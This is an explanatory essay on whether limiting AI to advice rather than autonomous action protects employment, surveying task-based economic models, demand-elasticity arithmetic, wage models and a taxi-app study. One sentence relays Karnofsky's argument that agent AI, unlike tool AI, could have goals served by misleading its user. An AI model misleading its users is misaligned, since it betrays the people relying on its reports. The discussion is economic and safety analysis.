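# Does restricting AI to advice rather than action protect employment?

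## What does limiting AI to advice mean, and why would it protect jobs?

A bank's lending software can score an application and recommend approval, leaving a loan officer to decide and sign, or it can approve the application itself and release the money. The scoring may be the same in both cases, but a person takes the last step in the first and the software takes it in the second. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have argued that a person should keep that step, some for safety and some for the sake of working people. People often expect that machines that only advise will leave people in work, because somebody must still act on the advice.

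Advice-only AI may inform, recommend or draft, but a person must decide and carry out the action. An AI agent carries out actions itself, with or without a person watching. A human in the loop is an arrangement in which a person must review or approve a machine's output before it takes effect. Economists say that a technology complements workers if it raises demand for their labour, and substitutes for them if it lowers that demand. Because these terms describe a technology's effect on demand for labour, not what it is allowed to do, an AI that only advises does not by definition complement workers.

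### Where advice ends

In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished "tool" AI from "agent" AI by their instructions. Both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a data set. A tool then summarises the calculation for its user, including the best action, its probable results and other actions that score well. An agent carries out the best action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver free to ignore it. He added that in most modern software the calculation is separable from the step that follows, so a programmer can set the same program to run either way.

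That separability creates awkward cases. Suppose the bank's software drafts an approval letter, and the officer reads it and sends it. This is still advice, since nothing happens until the officer acts. If the screen opens with "approve" already selected but the officer still has to click, the software is still advising, though approving now takes less effort than refusing. If the loan goes through at five o'clock unless the officer objects, the software has acted and the officer only holds a veto. Batch approval is harder to classify. An officer who releases two hundred recommended loans with one click has formally made two hundred decisions, so the arrangement meets the definition of advice-only AI, but the officer seems to have done almost no work.

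A program can also go from advising to acting without anyone rewriting it. A system administrator, commenting on Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, the longer essay that the tool argument comes from, described the usual routine as building something that answers a question and, once it does so reliably, giving it the power to act with as little human input as possible.

A sign-off rule requires a person to approve an output but doesn't specify how much time or how many people this takes, so an officer who reviews the output carefully and one who approves it with a single click both comply. A staffing floor instead sets a minimum number of workers or a maximum workload for each worker.

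### The claim at its strongest

If AI can only advise, a person must still decide and act in each case. Labour per case, the human time needed to finish one loan, scan or customer call, can fall as the advice improves, but not to zero, because somebody must at least read the advice and respond to it. A bank that wants to lend more therefore needs more human time, however good its software becomes, while a bank whose AI can act on its own could double its lending without hiring anyone. Requiring a person's consent for each loan also gives that person bargaining power and makes them hard to dismiss.

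This is a respectable argument, but it settles very little, because the rule keeps labour per case above zero without specifying how far above. If software turns a two-hour assessment into a five-minute check, the bank has still obeyed the rule, but most of the hours have gone. What remains is largely review time, the part of labour per case spent checking the machine's advice.

### Who makes the claim

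None of the best-known advocates of AI as a tool makes the jobs argument in quite this form, and Karnofsky does not make it at all. His argument is about safety. He wrote that general AI in tool mode could be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than the same AI in agent mode, because a tool has no goal that misleading its user would serve. People who present tool AI as a way to protect jobs are therefore using the term for a different purpose. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, traces it to Karnofsky's 2011 exchange with Jaan Tallinn, an investor with an interest in AI risk.

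Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) asks governments to ban systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, partly by capping the computing power that goes into them, and to encourage "Tool AI" instead. He expects that under such a ban "many fewer jobs will be wholesale replaced by AI agents". But he also writes that "huge labor displacement is still probable over a period of years", and he thinks some universal basic income or grant of assets will probably be necessary. On wages, he relies on modelling by the economist Anton Korinek and collaborators, in which pay rises as more pieces of jobs are automated, up to a point, and then collapses. Aguirre wants the ban to keep the economy from reaching that point.

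His Tool AI is also broader than advice-only AI, because it includes an auction-bidding bot, which acts rather than advises. When the machine is far more capable than the person it advises, and that person cannot follow the basis of the decision, he calls the label "advice" "disingenuous". He still held the general position in May 2026, when he argued on the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements* for purpose-built tools under meaningful human control.

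In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) contrasts automation, in which machines replicate what people already do, with augmentation, in which machines let people do things they never could before. He argues that augmented workers remain indispensable and so keep their bargaining power. Employment can also grow. Jet engines greatly increased the passenger-miles one pilot could fly in an hour, and demand for air travel grew so much that the number of pilots rose. He warns that newer technologies may not repeat this pattern.

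The pilots did well because passengers bought more flights, not because self-flying aircraft were banned. The indispensability Brynjolfsson describes comes from knowledge that exists only in a worker's head. A legal right to take the final action also makes a worker necessary, but if the task takes a week to learn, the employer can replace that worker with almost anyone.

The fullest and most recent economic treatment is by Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026). In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, they define pro-worker technologies as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities". They sort technologies into five kinds: those that make workers better at their existing tasks, make machines better at theirs, automate tasks, let less expert workers do an expert's task, or create new tasks. They consider only the last kind unambiguously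 good for workers. They expect AI to be more useful as a collaborator than as a replacement in many skilled jobs, because a machine that works alone must be almost flawless, whereas a stethoscope or a laser level only has to make its user better. But this forecast about what will work gives no grounds for forbidding AI from working alone.

The popular version is even looser. An opinion piece in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) reported a prediction by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that half of entry-level positions in fields like law, consulting and finance could disappear in a few years. It contrasted his view with that of optimists who expect AI to be a tool that makes white-collar workers more productive, though higher productivity would not guarantee that those workers keep their jobs.

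### Forbidding action, or designing for workers

Calling for AI to be a "tool" can mean either of two proposals. The first is to ban machines from taking the last step in a task. The second is for developers, employers and governments to choose to build AI that raises the value of what workers know. The economists favour the second. Brynjolfsson argues that the incentives to automate are excessive, though he told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that automation and augmentation can both create benefits. Acemoglu and colleagues offer nine policy directions, including tax reform, stronger competition and a larger voice for workers. None of the nine would forbid machines to act, and one would loosen occupational licensing, which also reserves tasks for approved people.

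Taxing automation is a gentler approach, and its estimated effect on employment is modest. Chicago Booth's *A.I. Is Going to Disrupt the Labor Market* describes a calculation by Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo in which a US automation tax of 10.15 percent, with other taxes unchanged, raises employment by 1.14 percent.

An imaginary product in the paper by Acemoglu and colleagues shows how far apart the two proposals are. The "Aviation Maintenance Automator" uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to guide even an uncertified technician through inspecting and repairing an aircraft. The technician does all the physical work, so a ban on machine action would allow the product, provided the technician could refuse an instruction. Yet the three economists class it as pure automation. The United States had 161,000 aircraft mechanics in 2024, with median pay of $79,000, and airlines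 would have no reason to pay that much to someone who only follows instructions. A second imaginary product, the "AMT Assistant", recommends tests and procedures to a trained mechanic who applies their own judgement, and the economists regard it as much closer to pro-worker. Both products give advice, but if anything a strict ban is more likely to affect the Assistant, since it also completes required paperwork and might well file it.

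The same difficulty arises with a product already in use, an assistant from the electrical company Schneider Electric. It summarises machine data and drafts maintenance recommendations, which an engineer then corrects. The average time per report has reportedly halved. Acemoglu and colleagues still expect demand for engineers and electricians to rise, though they have no data on wages. But if the number of reports stays the same, the work takes half the hours, even with an engineer correcting the drafts.

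The economist Joshua Gans doubts that anyone can identify pro-worker tools beforehand. In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, he finds the definition paradoxical because spreading a capability to more workers makes it less scarce, and scarcity is a large part of why expertise is well paid. He points out that schooling does the same, yet nobody calls it bad for workers. This is a stronger objection to the design approach than to the ban, which an inspector could at least test for. But the test would check who pressed the button, which is poor evidence of how many people the bank employs.

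### What "protecting employment" can mean

"Protecting employment" can refer to at least four things: headcount, wages, entry-level openings, and authority over the work. A policy can protect one of these while harming another.

Employment of taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the United States rose by around 60 percent between 2000 and 2018, while their average earnings fell relative to the rest of the economy. Acemoglu and colleagues think app-based ride-hailing probably explains both changes. The apps removed the need to know the streets and to have a taxi medallion, the costly permit that had kept newcomers out. For most of that period, a person still did all the driving. Although the number of jobs grew, established drivers could reasonably have thought the change was bad for them.

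Entry-level openings can disappear while headcount barely changes. A firm that keeps every current employee but stops recruiting shrinks only as people leave, and the harm falls on those who were never hired. AI advice can also help newcomers. The imaginary AMT Assistant brings novices to expert performance sooner, which benefits them but disadvantages the experienced mechanics with whom they now compete.

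Authority is the hardest of the four to count. Acemoglu and colleagues compare a conversational assistant that prompts cleaning staff through their tasks with Amazon's Flex app, which the company uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that the two use similar technology, and attribute the difference to intention. The assistant's makers want to support workers' autonomy, while Flex appears to serve central control. An advice-only rule would require a manager to decide on each dismissal, but it would not stop the app from directing drivers' daily work.

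### Two comparisons

Whether advice-only AI protects jobs can also depend on the baseline, which could be employment with no AI or employment with AI that may also act.

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications a week and each takes an officer two hours. At 40 hours a week, it needs 50 officers. Software that advises officers cuts the time to one hour, so the bank needs only 25. An agent that decides 90% of applications itself, and leaves the rest to officers who still take two hours each, reduces the number to five. Limiting AI to advice therefore saves 20 jobs compared with using the agent, but still eliminates 25 compared with using no AI. If cheaper lending doubled the number of applications, the bank would need 50 officers with the advisory software and ten with the agent. The effect on jobs therefore depends largely on how strongly volume responds to price, which economists have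 formal models for.

An AI agent that takes over some tasks does not always eliminate the job. As David Autor and James Manyika point out in *A Better Way to Think About AI* (The Atlantic, 2025), automating tasks is different from automating whole jobs. A loan officer who no longer approves loans may still need to find customers and chase bad debts.

Aguirre forecasts that fewer jobs would be lost than under unrestricted AI, but still a great many compared with today. Brynjolfsson's pilots are relevant only to the comparison with no new technology.

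Limiting AI to advice would now forbid things that businesses already do. The comparison between AI that advises and AI that acts used to be mostly hypothetical. In March 2025 Aguirre could still write that general-purpose AI "generally does not take actions on its own". By late 2026 agents are in wide use. Driverless taxis are the most visible kind, and Acemoglu and colleagues described them in February 2026 as rolling out across American metropolitan areas.

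## What do task-based models predict when a machine gives the advice?

Economists usually study automation with a task-based model, which treats a job as a bundle of tasks and assigns each task to a person or a machine. Older models assumed that technology made all labour, or all machinery, uniformly more productive. They are too coarse to describe lending software, which takes over assessing the borrower and leaves the rest of the loan officer's job unchanged.

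### Displacement, productivity and reinstatement

The task model in its modern form comes from Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit rules, and nonroutine if nobody understood the rules well enough to program them. Output in their model is

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

where L_R is routine labour, C is computing, L_N is nonroutine labour, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of nonroutine work. Computing and routine labour add together, so an employer can swap one for the other, and routine workers cannot earn more than the computing that would replace them. Nonroutine labour multiplies the total. As computing gets cheaper and firms use more of it, an hour of nonroutine work therefore produces more.

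The equation strongly supports the view that AI advice will complement workers. Autor and colleagues illustrate it with examples that amount to advice: thorough bibliographic searches improve legal research, and timely market information improves managers' decisions. In US data for 1960 to 1998, they found that routine work declined from the 1970s while analytic and interactive work grew, and that the shift was concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest.

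But the result holds only while machines do only routine tasks. Driving through city traffic was one of the 2003 examples of a task nobody could program, and driverless taxis now do it. Software that diagnoses a fault or assesses a borrower likewise substitutes for L_N instead of complementing it. The model also cannot show unemployment, because every worker in it always has work and only the tasks and pay change.

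Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, build on their 2018 model and do not sort tasks by whether they are routine. They order an industry's tasks from N − 1 to N by how well people do them compared with machines. Machines do every task up to a point I, and people do the rest. When automation moves I upwards, people lose tasks, so labour receives a smaller share of the industry's income (the displacement effect). Production also becomes cheaper, so output grows and firms want more labour for the tasks that people still do (the productivity effect). New tasks for people move N upwards and bring labour back into production (the reinstatement effect).

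Task-based models measure labour demand by the wage bill, which equals value added multiplied by labour's share. Automation raises value added and lowers labour's share, so the wage bill can rise or fall. Workers are most at risk from what Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so technologies", which are only slightly better or cheaper than the people they replace. Their example is automated customer service, which displaced staff without saving much. A technology that is much better or cheaper also displaces people, but it cuts costs so much that output may grow enough to offset the displacement.

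Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that in the United States between 1947 and 1987, displacement reduced labour demand by 0.48 percent a year and reinstatement raised it by 0.47 percent. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement rose to 0.70 percent a year and reinstatement fell to 0.35 percent. They infer both effects from changes in labour's share of income that wages and capital costs do not explain, so anything else that lowered the share would look like displacement. They also measure labour demand by the wage bill, which combines pay and headcount, so a fall in it need not mean fewer jobs.

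### Advising is itself a task

In this framework, assessing a borrower is a task, and so is finding the relevant clause in a contract. When software does either one, I rises and displacement follows, whether or not a person then acts on the result. The worker keeps the job, but software now does part of it.

Reviewing the advice is a new task for people, so a little labour comes back through reinstatement. If the employer bought the software to save time, reinstatement can't bring back much, because the employer would drop any advice that took longer to check than the diagnosis used to take.

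Workers would have little to fear from advice that made them better at the whole job instead of automating part of it. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, a technology that makes people more productive at every task raises labour demand as long as σ, the ease with which firms substitute between tasks, is greater than one minus labour's share of income. They use an estimate of 0.8 for σ, so any labour share above 20 percent is enough. But lending software that scores applications does only one of a loan officer's tasks, so this result does not apply to it.

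Some advice does come closer to improving a worker's performance without replacing any of their time. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, divide a decision into parts, including prediction, judgment and action. Prediction uses existing data to fill in missing information, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Judgment weighs the possible outcomes, including how bad it would be to refuse a good borrower. They argue that current AI is a prediction technology. A prediction has value only when someone uses it to make a decision, so cheaper prediction can make human decisions more valuable.

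Their clearest case is bail. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant must predict whether that person will flee or commit another crime. Simulations they cite suggest that software could predict this well enough to cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people. The judge would work about the same hours. Emergency doctors make a similar prediction when they decide whom to test for a heart attack, and better predictions could even create work for surgeons by finding high-risk patients whom doctors now miss. In both cases the human prediction took hardly any time, so automating it would displace very little labour.

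Gmail's Smart Reply is advice-only AI in the strictest sense. It suggests three replies to an email, and the user can pick one, write another or send nothing. Agrawal and colleagues searched the US government's occupational database for jobs that involve preparing replies to routine correspondence, and found nine. A bank teller or loan clerk who uses Smart Reply saves some time and still decides what to send. But an executive assistant typically drafts replies for somebody else to approve, and the software replaces that work.

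Like the assistant, many workers are advisers, including the paralegal who reads contracts for a lawyer and the analyst who prepares a file for a loan committee. A ban on machine action reserves the final step for a person, but these workers never performed that step. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, reaches the same result in a formal model of how employers divide tasks into jobs. In the model, protecting a bundle of tasks can preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert job that used to include the automated part.

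Judgment does not reliably protect employment either. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) showed in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that better prediction raises the value of some kinds of judgment and lowers the value of others, and that people will hand some decisions to a machine even when human input would improve them. A ban on machine action would at least keep a person involved in those decisions, but it is unclear how much that person would do.

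### Whether the machine takes the expert part

Two jobs can lose the same number of tasks to a machine and still have opposite changes in employment and pay. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compare accounting clerks with stock and inventory clerks, whose routine tasks computers took over during the same decades. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

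The explanation assumes that workers can do any task at or below their level of expertise but none above it, and that anyone who holds a job must be able to do all the tasks in it that machines do not. Computers took over the simpler parts of accounting, such as basic bookkeeping, and left the problems that require training. Fewer people qualified for what remained, and they earned more. Computers took over the harder parts of inventory clerks' work, such as checking prices, and left counting and stocking. More people could then do the job, so employment rose and pay fell. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations.

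Applied to advice, this suggests that keeping people in their jobs may not protect their pay. Diagnosis is often the expert part of a job, and carrying out the result is often easier. If AI advises on loans and the officer only has to confirm, the job starts to look like the inventory clerk's, which more people could do for less money. But if the officer must know enough to catch the AI's mistakes, the job still requires the old expertise, even though the officer spends less time using it. So pay depends heavily on what the employer or the law expects of a reviewer. It also depends on what else the worker can do. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, by Freund and Mann, models workers who have different skills for different tasks, and finds that workers who are good at the remaining tasks do better than those whose strength was the task AI took over.

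The theory's employment predictions require some caution because Autor and Thompson assume that when a job's output gets cheaper, customers buy enough more of it to raise total spending. They acknowledge in a footnote that accounting clerks may instead have become so productive that demand for their work ran out. They also found that occupations that simply lost tasks tended to shrink, so making a job easier doesn't necessarily increase the number of people doing it.

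### When tasks depend on one another

In most of the models so far, an employer can automate one task without affecting how well people do the others. Several economists dropped that assumption in 2026, and one of their results supports limiting AI to advice.

*O-Ring Automation*, by Gans and Goldfarb, models work in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one bad task can ruin the whole product. It is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose a technician diagnoses correctly 80 percent of the time and repairs correctly 80 percent of the time, so 64 percent of jobs turn out well. If a machine diagnoses correctly 95 percent of the time, and the technician uses the time saved to repair more carefully and reaches 90 percent, about 86 percent of jobs turn out well. A good repair is now worth more because the diagnosis behind it is more likely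 to be right. Gans and Goldfarb show that workers' income can rise under partial automation for this reason.

A rule that reserved the last task for people would keep automation partial, much as Aguirre hopes to stop before wages collapse. This is probably the theory's best argument for the rule, but it concerns income rather than employment, and it assumes that workers spend the time they save on their remaining tasks. An employer satisfied with the present quality could instead maintain it with fewer technicians.

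The effect on employment also depends on whether an employer can separate a job's tasks. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, call a job a weak bundle if its tasks can be reassigned separately and a strong bundle if they can't. In a strong bundle, AI improves the worker's performance without replacing the worker. In a weak one, AI takes over some tasks and narrows the job, and it substitutes for workers once demand for the product is inelastic enough. A ban on machine action legally reserves the final step, such as a signature, for a person, but if the bundle is weak, the employer can still give the preparatory work to AI.

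*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) has the task-based model most relevant to review. In the model, a person can do a step by hand, or AI can do it and a person can check the result, which is called augmentation. If a check takes t minutes and the AI succeeds with probability q, the worker expects to spend t/q minutes, because every failure means another attempt and another check. If checking a suggested diagnosis takes ten minutes and the AI is right nine times in ten, the worker expects to spend about 11 minutes per case. If the AI is right only one time in four, the expected time rises to 40 minutes, and making the diagnosis by hand might be just as quick.

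AI can also run several steps in a row and present only the last result for checking. Demirer and colleagues call this a chain and treat its unchecked steps as automated. In their example, three steps would take a person 25, 6 and 8 units of time, or 39 in all. AI is good at the first and last steps but succeeds at the middle one only 30 percent of the time. If a person had to check every step the AI did, the work would take at least 35.4 units of human time, with the person doing the first two steps by hand. With one check at the end, the AI does all three steps and the human time falls to 15.6 units. Most of the AI's attempts fail, but retrying takes less human time than doing the steps by hand.

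Both arrangements have a human in the loop. A law requiring approval of the final output would permit 15.6 units, while one requiring approval of each step would keep the figure at 35.4, so how finely a rule divides the work may matter more than whether it requires a person at all. The model somewhat overstates the benefit of long chains because it assumes that a reviewer recognises every failure, and that checking a finished report takes no longer when the machine also gathered the data. It also takes output as given, so it shows hours per unit, not how many people have jobs.

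### From sixty minutes to thirty

To predict the effect on jobs from the effect on hours, economists need to know the elasticity of demand. This is the percentage by which the quantity customers buy rises when the price falls by one percent.

Suppose a case takes a worker 60 minutes, 40 to diagnose and 20 to act. An AI adviser then takes over the diagnosis, and the worker spends 10 minutes reviewing it before acting as before. This halves the labour per case to 30 minutes, so if the number of cases stays the same, half the jobs disappear.

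But the price falls too, by half if labour is the whole price. With a demand elasticity of e, the number of cases is multiplied by 0.5^(−e). Each case needs half the labour, so employment is multiplied by 0.5 × 0.5^(−e), or 0.5^(1−e). At e = 0.5, 100 workers become 71. At e = 1, the extra cases exactly offset the labour saved on each case, and employment stays at 100. At e = 2, it doubles to 200.

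Labour is rarely the whole price, however. If it is half, and the rest covers costs such as premises and equipment, halving the labour per case reduces the price by only 25 percent. The number of cases must still double to keep everyone employed, which now requires an e of about 2.4.

If the machine also acts, but a worker still reviews each case for ten minutes, labour per case falls to a sixth of the original. If the price consists entirely of labour costs, employment is multiplied by (1/6)^(1−e), where e is the price elasticity of demand. This is 0.41 at e = 0.5 and 6 at e = 2. The table shows how many workers an industry that began with 100 would employ.

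| Elasticity of demand | Labour is the whole price: AI advises | Labour is the whole price: AI also acts | Labour is half the price: AI advises | Labour is half the price: AI also acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71 | 41 | 58 | 22 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 29 |
| 2 | 200 | 600 | 89 | 49 |
| 3 | 400 | 3,600 | 119 | 84 |

If labour makes up the whole price and the elasticity of demand is 2, a ban on machine action would leave the industry with 200 workers instead of 600, because the service stays expensive and customers who would have bought it at the lower price do without. If the elasticity is below 1, the ban saves jobs compared with letting the machine act, but there are still fewer jobs than before the AI arrived. So when labour is the whole price, limiting AI to advice can never result in more jobs than both letting it act and not having it at all.

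When labour makes up half the price, banning AI from acting keeps more people employed than letting it act at every elasticity up to about 4.4, because the other costs limit how far the price can fall. Between about 2.4 and 4.4, employment is higher with advice-only AI than with either alternative. In the last row of the table, for example, there are 119 workers with advice-only AI, 100 without AI and 84 with a machine that acts. The popular claim is true without qualification only in this range, which requires customers to respond very strongly to price.

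These figures assume that the software costs nothing, that the quality of the service stays the same and that employers pass the whole saving on to customers. An employer with few competitors may keep some of the saving. If labour is the whole price and the employer keeps half the saving as profit, the price falls by 25 percent instead of 50. At an elasticity of 2, employment then falls from 100 workers to 89 instead of rising to 200. The example also holds hourly pay fixed, but an industry trying to hire six times as many people would have to pay them more, which would limit the growth. If the advice made the job easier, as happened with inventory clerks' jobs, pay might fall, which would lower the price and bring in more work.

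The shakiest assumption is that elasticity stays constant. Bessen (2019), in *Automation and Jobs*, studied two centuries of the US textile, steel and car industries. At first demand was so elastic that automation created jobs. Bessen points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* that all three industries had decades of strong job growth while productivity rose very rapidly. Once people had most of the cloth, steel and cars they wanted, further price cuts sold little more, and employment fell. An industry can therefore move up the table over time, from the rows where cheaper work creates jobs to those where it destroys them, so the same rule about AI could reduce employment in one decade and protect it in another.

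Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* quotes a more hopeful version of the argument, which Amodei made in May 2026: if AI automates 90 percent of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent". For that to keep everyone employed at the same hours, customers must buy ten times as much. A price elasticity of demand of 1 is enough if labour makes up the whole price, but it must be nearly 3.9 if labour makes up half.

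### At zero minutes

Once a case needs no human time, handling cases employs nobody, however elastic demand is. The number of cases stays finite because nobody buys an infinite number of loans, and even a fully automatic service has some costs that keep its price above zero. The simple formula does not show this limit. With an elasticity of 2 and labour as the whole price, cutting the human time per case from an hour to one minute would raise employment to 60 times its original level, and the figure keeps growing as the time shrinks further.

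A ban on machine action prevents that outcome as long as people still buy the service. But the minimum labour it guarantees, the time to review the advice plus the time to act on it, can be very small. Suppose better software cuts the review in the example from ten minutes to two, and a better screen cuts the action from 20 minutes to one. If labour makes up half the price of the service and the elasticity of demand is 2, the industry then needs 18 workers instead of the original 100.

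## Who gains and who loses if AI may advise but not act?

Task-based models mostly concern how much labour an industry needs. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2025) examine which people gain and which lose. Of the formal models, theirs comes closest to the advice-only proposal because it compares wages in the same economy without AI, with AI that can only advise ("non-autonomous"), and with AI that can also do the work ("autonomous").

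### Workers, solvers and the cost of help

The model describes knowledge work, such as drafting contracts or answering customers. Each project takes one person's whole working time and involves one problem, whose difficulty is a random number between 0 and 1. A person with knowledge z, also between 0 and 1, can solve any problem no harder than z, so someone with z = 0.5 finishes half of their projects alone. A project is worth 1 if finished and nothing otherwise.

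A worker who gets stuck can ask a more knowledgeable colleague, called a solver. Each question costs the solver a fixed amount of time, h, whether or not the solver knows the answer. A worker with knowledge z gets stuck on a fraction 1 − z of projects, so the number of workers one solver can help is

n(z) = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

If h is 0.5, a solver can help two workers who know nothing, or four who can each solve half of their problems themselves. The people who know most become solvers, because they can then apply their knowledge to many projects instead of one.

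In the model, AI is computing power that firms can rent, and every copy has the same fixed knowledge. There is more computing power than people could consult, but not enough to pursue every available project. When AI may act, a firm can use it as a worker, which pursues projects, or as a solver, which gives advice. Restricting AI to advice leaves only the solver role, so a person has to pursue every project.

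### Why idle computers raise wages

If workers know nothing, the AI has knowledge of 0.85, and h = 0.5, one AI solver can help two workers. Their projects succeed 85 percent of the time, so together they produce 1.70.

If AI may act, the owner of the computing power could have the AI work on projects by itself and earn 0.85, so the owner won't rent it out as an adviser for less. The firm pays 0.85 for the AI and has 0.85 left. Because firms compete for workers, all of what is left goes to wages, and each worker earns 0.425.

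If AI may only advise, computing power has no other use, so some of it stays idle. Owners of idle machines undercut one another until the rent falls to zero. The firm then keeps the whole 1.70, and each worker earns 0.85. The wage doubles, although the quality of the advice has not changed. Without AI, each worker would earn about 0.36.

The table applies the paper's equations to other people in the same economy, assuming equal numbers of people at every level of knowledge.

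| Problems the person can solve alone | Wage without AI | Wage if AI only advises | Wage if AI may also act |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.425 |
| 50 percent | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| 85 percent | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| All | 1.58 | 1.24 | 2.00 |
| Average over everyone | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

### Winners and losers

Proposition 6 of the paper contains the main results on advice-only AI, and they do not depend on the particular numbers in the table.

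Total output is always lower when AI may only advise, because the restriction idles computing power that could have finished projects. For example, with enough computing power for three AI workers per person, output per person is 3.26 if AI may act and 0.87 if it may only advise. But 2.55 of the 3.26 goes to the owners of the computing power, and people earn only 0.71 on average from their work. These owners bear the loss from a ban on AI acting, according to *Introducing AI Agents*, a summary by the student Pablo Balsinde of a talk by Talamàs on the paper. If the owners are mostly in rich countries, the ban also affects how income is divided between countries.

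The least knowledgeable people do better with advice-only AI than with either alternative, because AI no longer competes with them for projects and its advice is free. They also need the advice most often, and an AI that helps only when someone is stuck benefits "those who get stuck a lot" (Balsinde's notes).

In the example, roughly the most knowledgeable fifth of people are worse off with advice-only AI than with no AI. Without AI, they earn a premium because they can answer questions that others can't, but advice-only AI answers most of those questions for free. The share of people who work as solvers falls from about 24 percent to less than 2 percent, and the rest of the former solvers go back to handling projects themselves. This result counts against using advice-only AI to protect professionals, since advising is much of what senior professionals do.

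The most knowledgeable people prefer AI that may act. Someone who can solve every problem could supervise about 13 AI workers, each of which gets stuck on 15 percent of its projects. With that person's help every project succeeds, so each AI worker produces 1 and costs 0.85 to rent. The supervisor keeps the 0.15 difference on each worker, for a total wage of 2.00. Under an advice-only rule, this person has no AI workers to supervise and has to compete with AI advisers. People with exactly the AI's level of knowledge do worst when AI may act, because any firm could rent the AI for 0.85 instead of hiring them.

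The lowest-paid workers gain only if the AI gives good advice. If it can solve no more than about 36 percent of problems, nobody uses it as an adviser, because the least knowledgeable worker can already earn about 0.36 with help from human solvers. With an AI that can solve 42.5 percent, limiting it to advice raises the lowest wage from 0.27 to 0.425 but lowers the average wage from 0.76 to 0.70. With the stronger AI in the table, the same limit raises the average wage from 0.71 to 0.87. In this example, workers as a group benefit from the restriction only once AI is strong.

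Wages also become much more equal. Everyone who can solve less than about 73 percent of problems earns the same 0.85, because their knowledge only saves an adviser's time, and that time is now free. The economist Luis Garicano, whose work on hierarchies the model builds on, calls this a "Great Compression" in his *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy* (2025). This compression would give most people little financial reason to learn more, but the model holds everyone's knowledge fixed, so it cannot show whether they would stop studying.

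In the published version of *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, non-autonomous AI helps people, and the least knowledgeable gain most. But according to a popular account of the research, IESE Insight's *How to understand AI’s potential impact on knowledge jobs*, people with more knowledge benefit more from it. The two probably differ because the definition of non-autonomous AI changed. In the paper's May 2024 version (Ide and Talamàs, 2024), it meant AI that needed human assistance, so people helped the machine.

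### What the model cannot show about jobs

Ide and Talamàs assume that there are always more projects than people and machines can take on, so everyone in their model has work, even people who know less than the AI. The model can therefore predict wages and roles under an advice-only rule, but not unemployment. This means a finding that the lowest wage doubles is not evidence that the rule saves jobs.

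An extension of the framework relaxes this assumption by letting computing power exceed the number of projects. AI that is allowed to act then puts everyone who knows less than it does out of work. Garicano sketches an alternative in which AI can only advise, and people keep doing the projects at compressed wages. This is the framework's closest support for the claim that restricting AI to advice protects jobs, but it appears only on a slide and is not a proved result.

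The result also depends on how the model treats time and prices. Each project occupies one person fully, with or without advice, so better advice makes more projects succeed but never lets one person do the work of two. The model therefore leaves out cases such as lending software that cuts an assessment from two hours to one. It also leaves out falling prices, because every finished project sells for 1 however many there are. These two omissions remove the main way advice could reduce employment.

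The AI in the model also never gives a wrong answer. It either solves the problem or fails to, and the worker spends no time checking. With real advice, someone has to notice the mistakes, and a worker who knows nothing would struggle to do so. The model therefore probably overstates how much the least knowledgeable workers would gain.

### Taxi drivers in Yokohama

*AI, Skill, and Productivity* (Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2022) partly tests the prediction that advice helps less skilled workers most. It examines AI Navi, an app for taxi drivers that forecasts demand and suggests routes where an empty taxi is likely to find a passenger. Drivers can ignore the suggestions, so the AI only advises. The developer let about 500 drivers in Yokohama, Japan, use the app for free in December 2019. The study analyses 62,309 searches by 520 drivers, where a search runs from one passenger's drop-off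 to the next pick-up on the street.

Drivers tended to switch the app on when passengers were scarce, so searches with it on lasted longer, averaging 15.6 minutes against 11.7 with it off. Kanazawa and colleagues therefore compared searches by the same driver with and without the app, adjusting for the city district and the exact date and hour. They found that the app shortened searches by 5.1 percent. They got a similar figure, 4.7 percent, when they predicted app use from how unfamiliar the last drop-off area was and how often the driver had used the app before.

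The app helped the less skilled drivers find passengers faster. Kanazawa and colleagues measured skill by how quickly each driver had found passengers in October and November, before the trial. The least skilled third saved 7.4 percent of their search time and the middle third saved 6.1 percent, while the estimate for the most skilled third was close to zero. The app narrowed the productivity gap between the top and bottom thirds by 14 percent. Skilled drivers followed its routes about as often as the others did, so they were not simply ignoring it.

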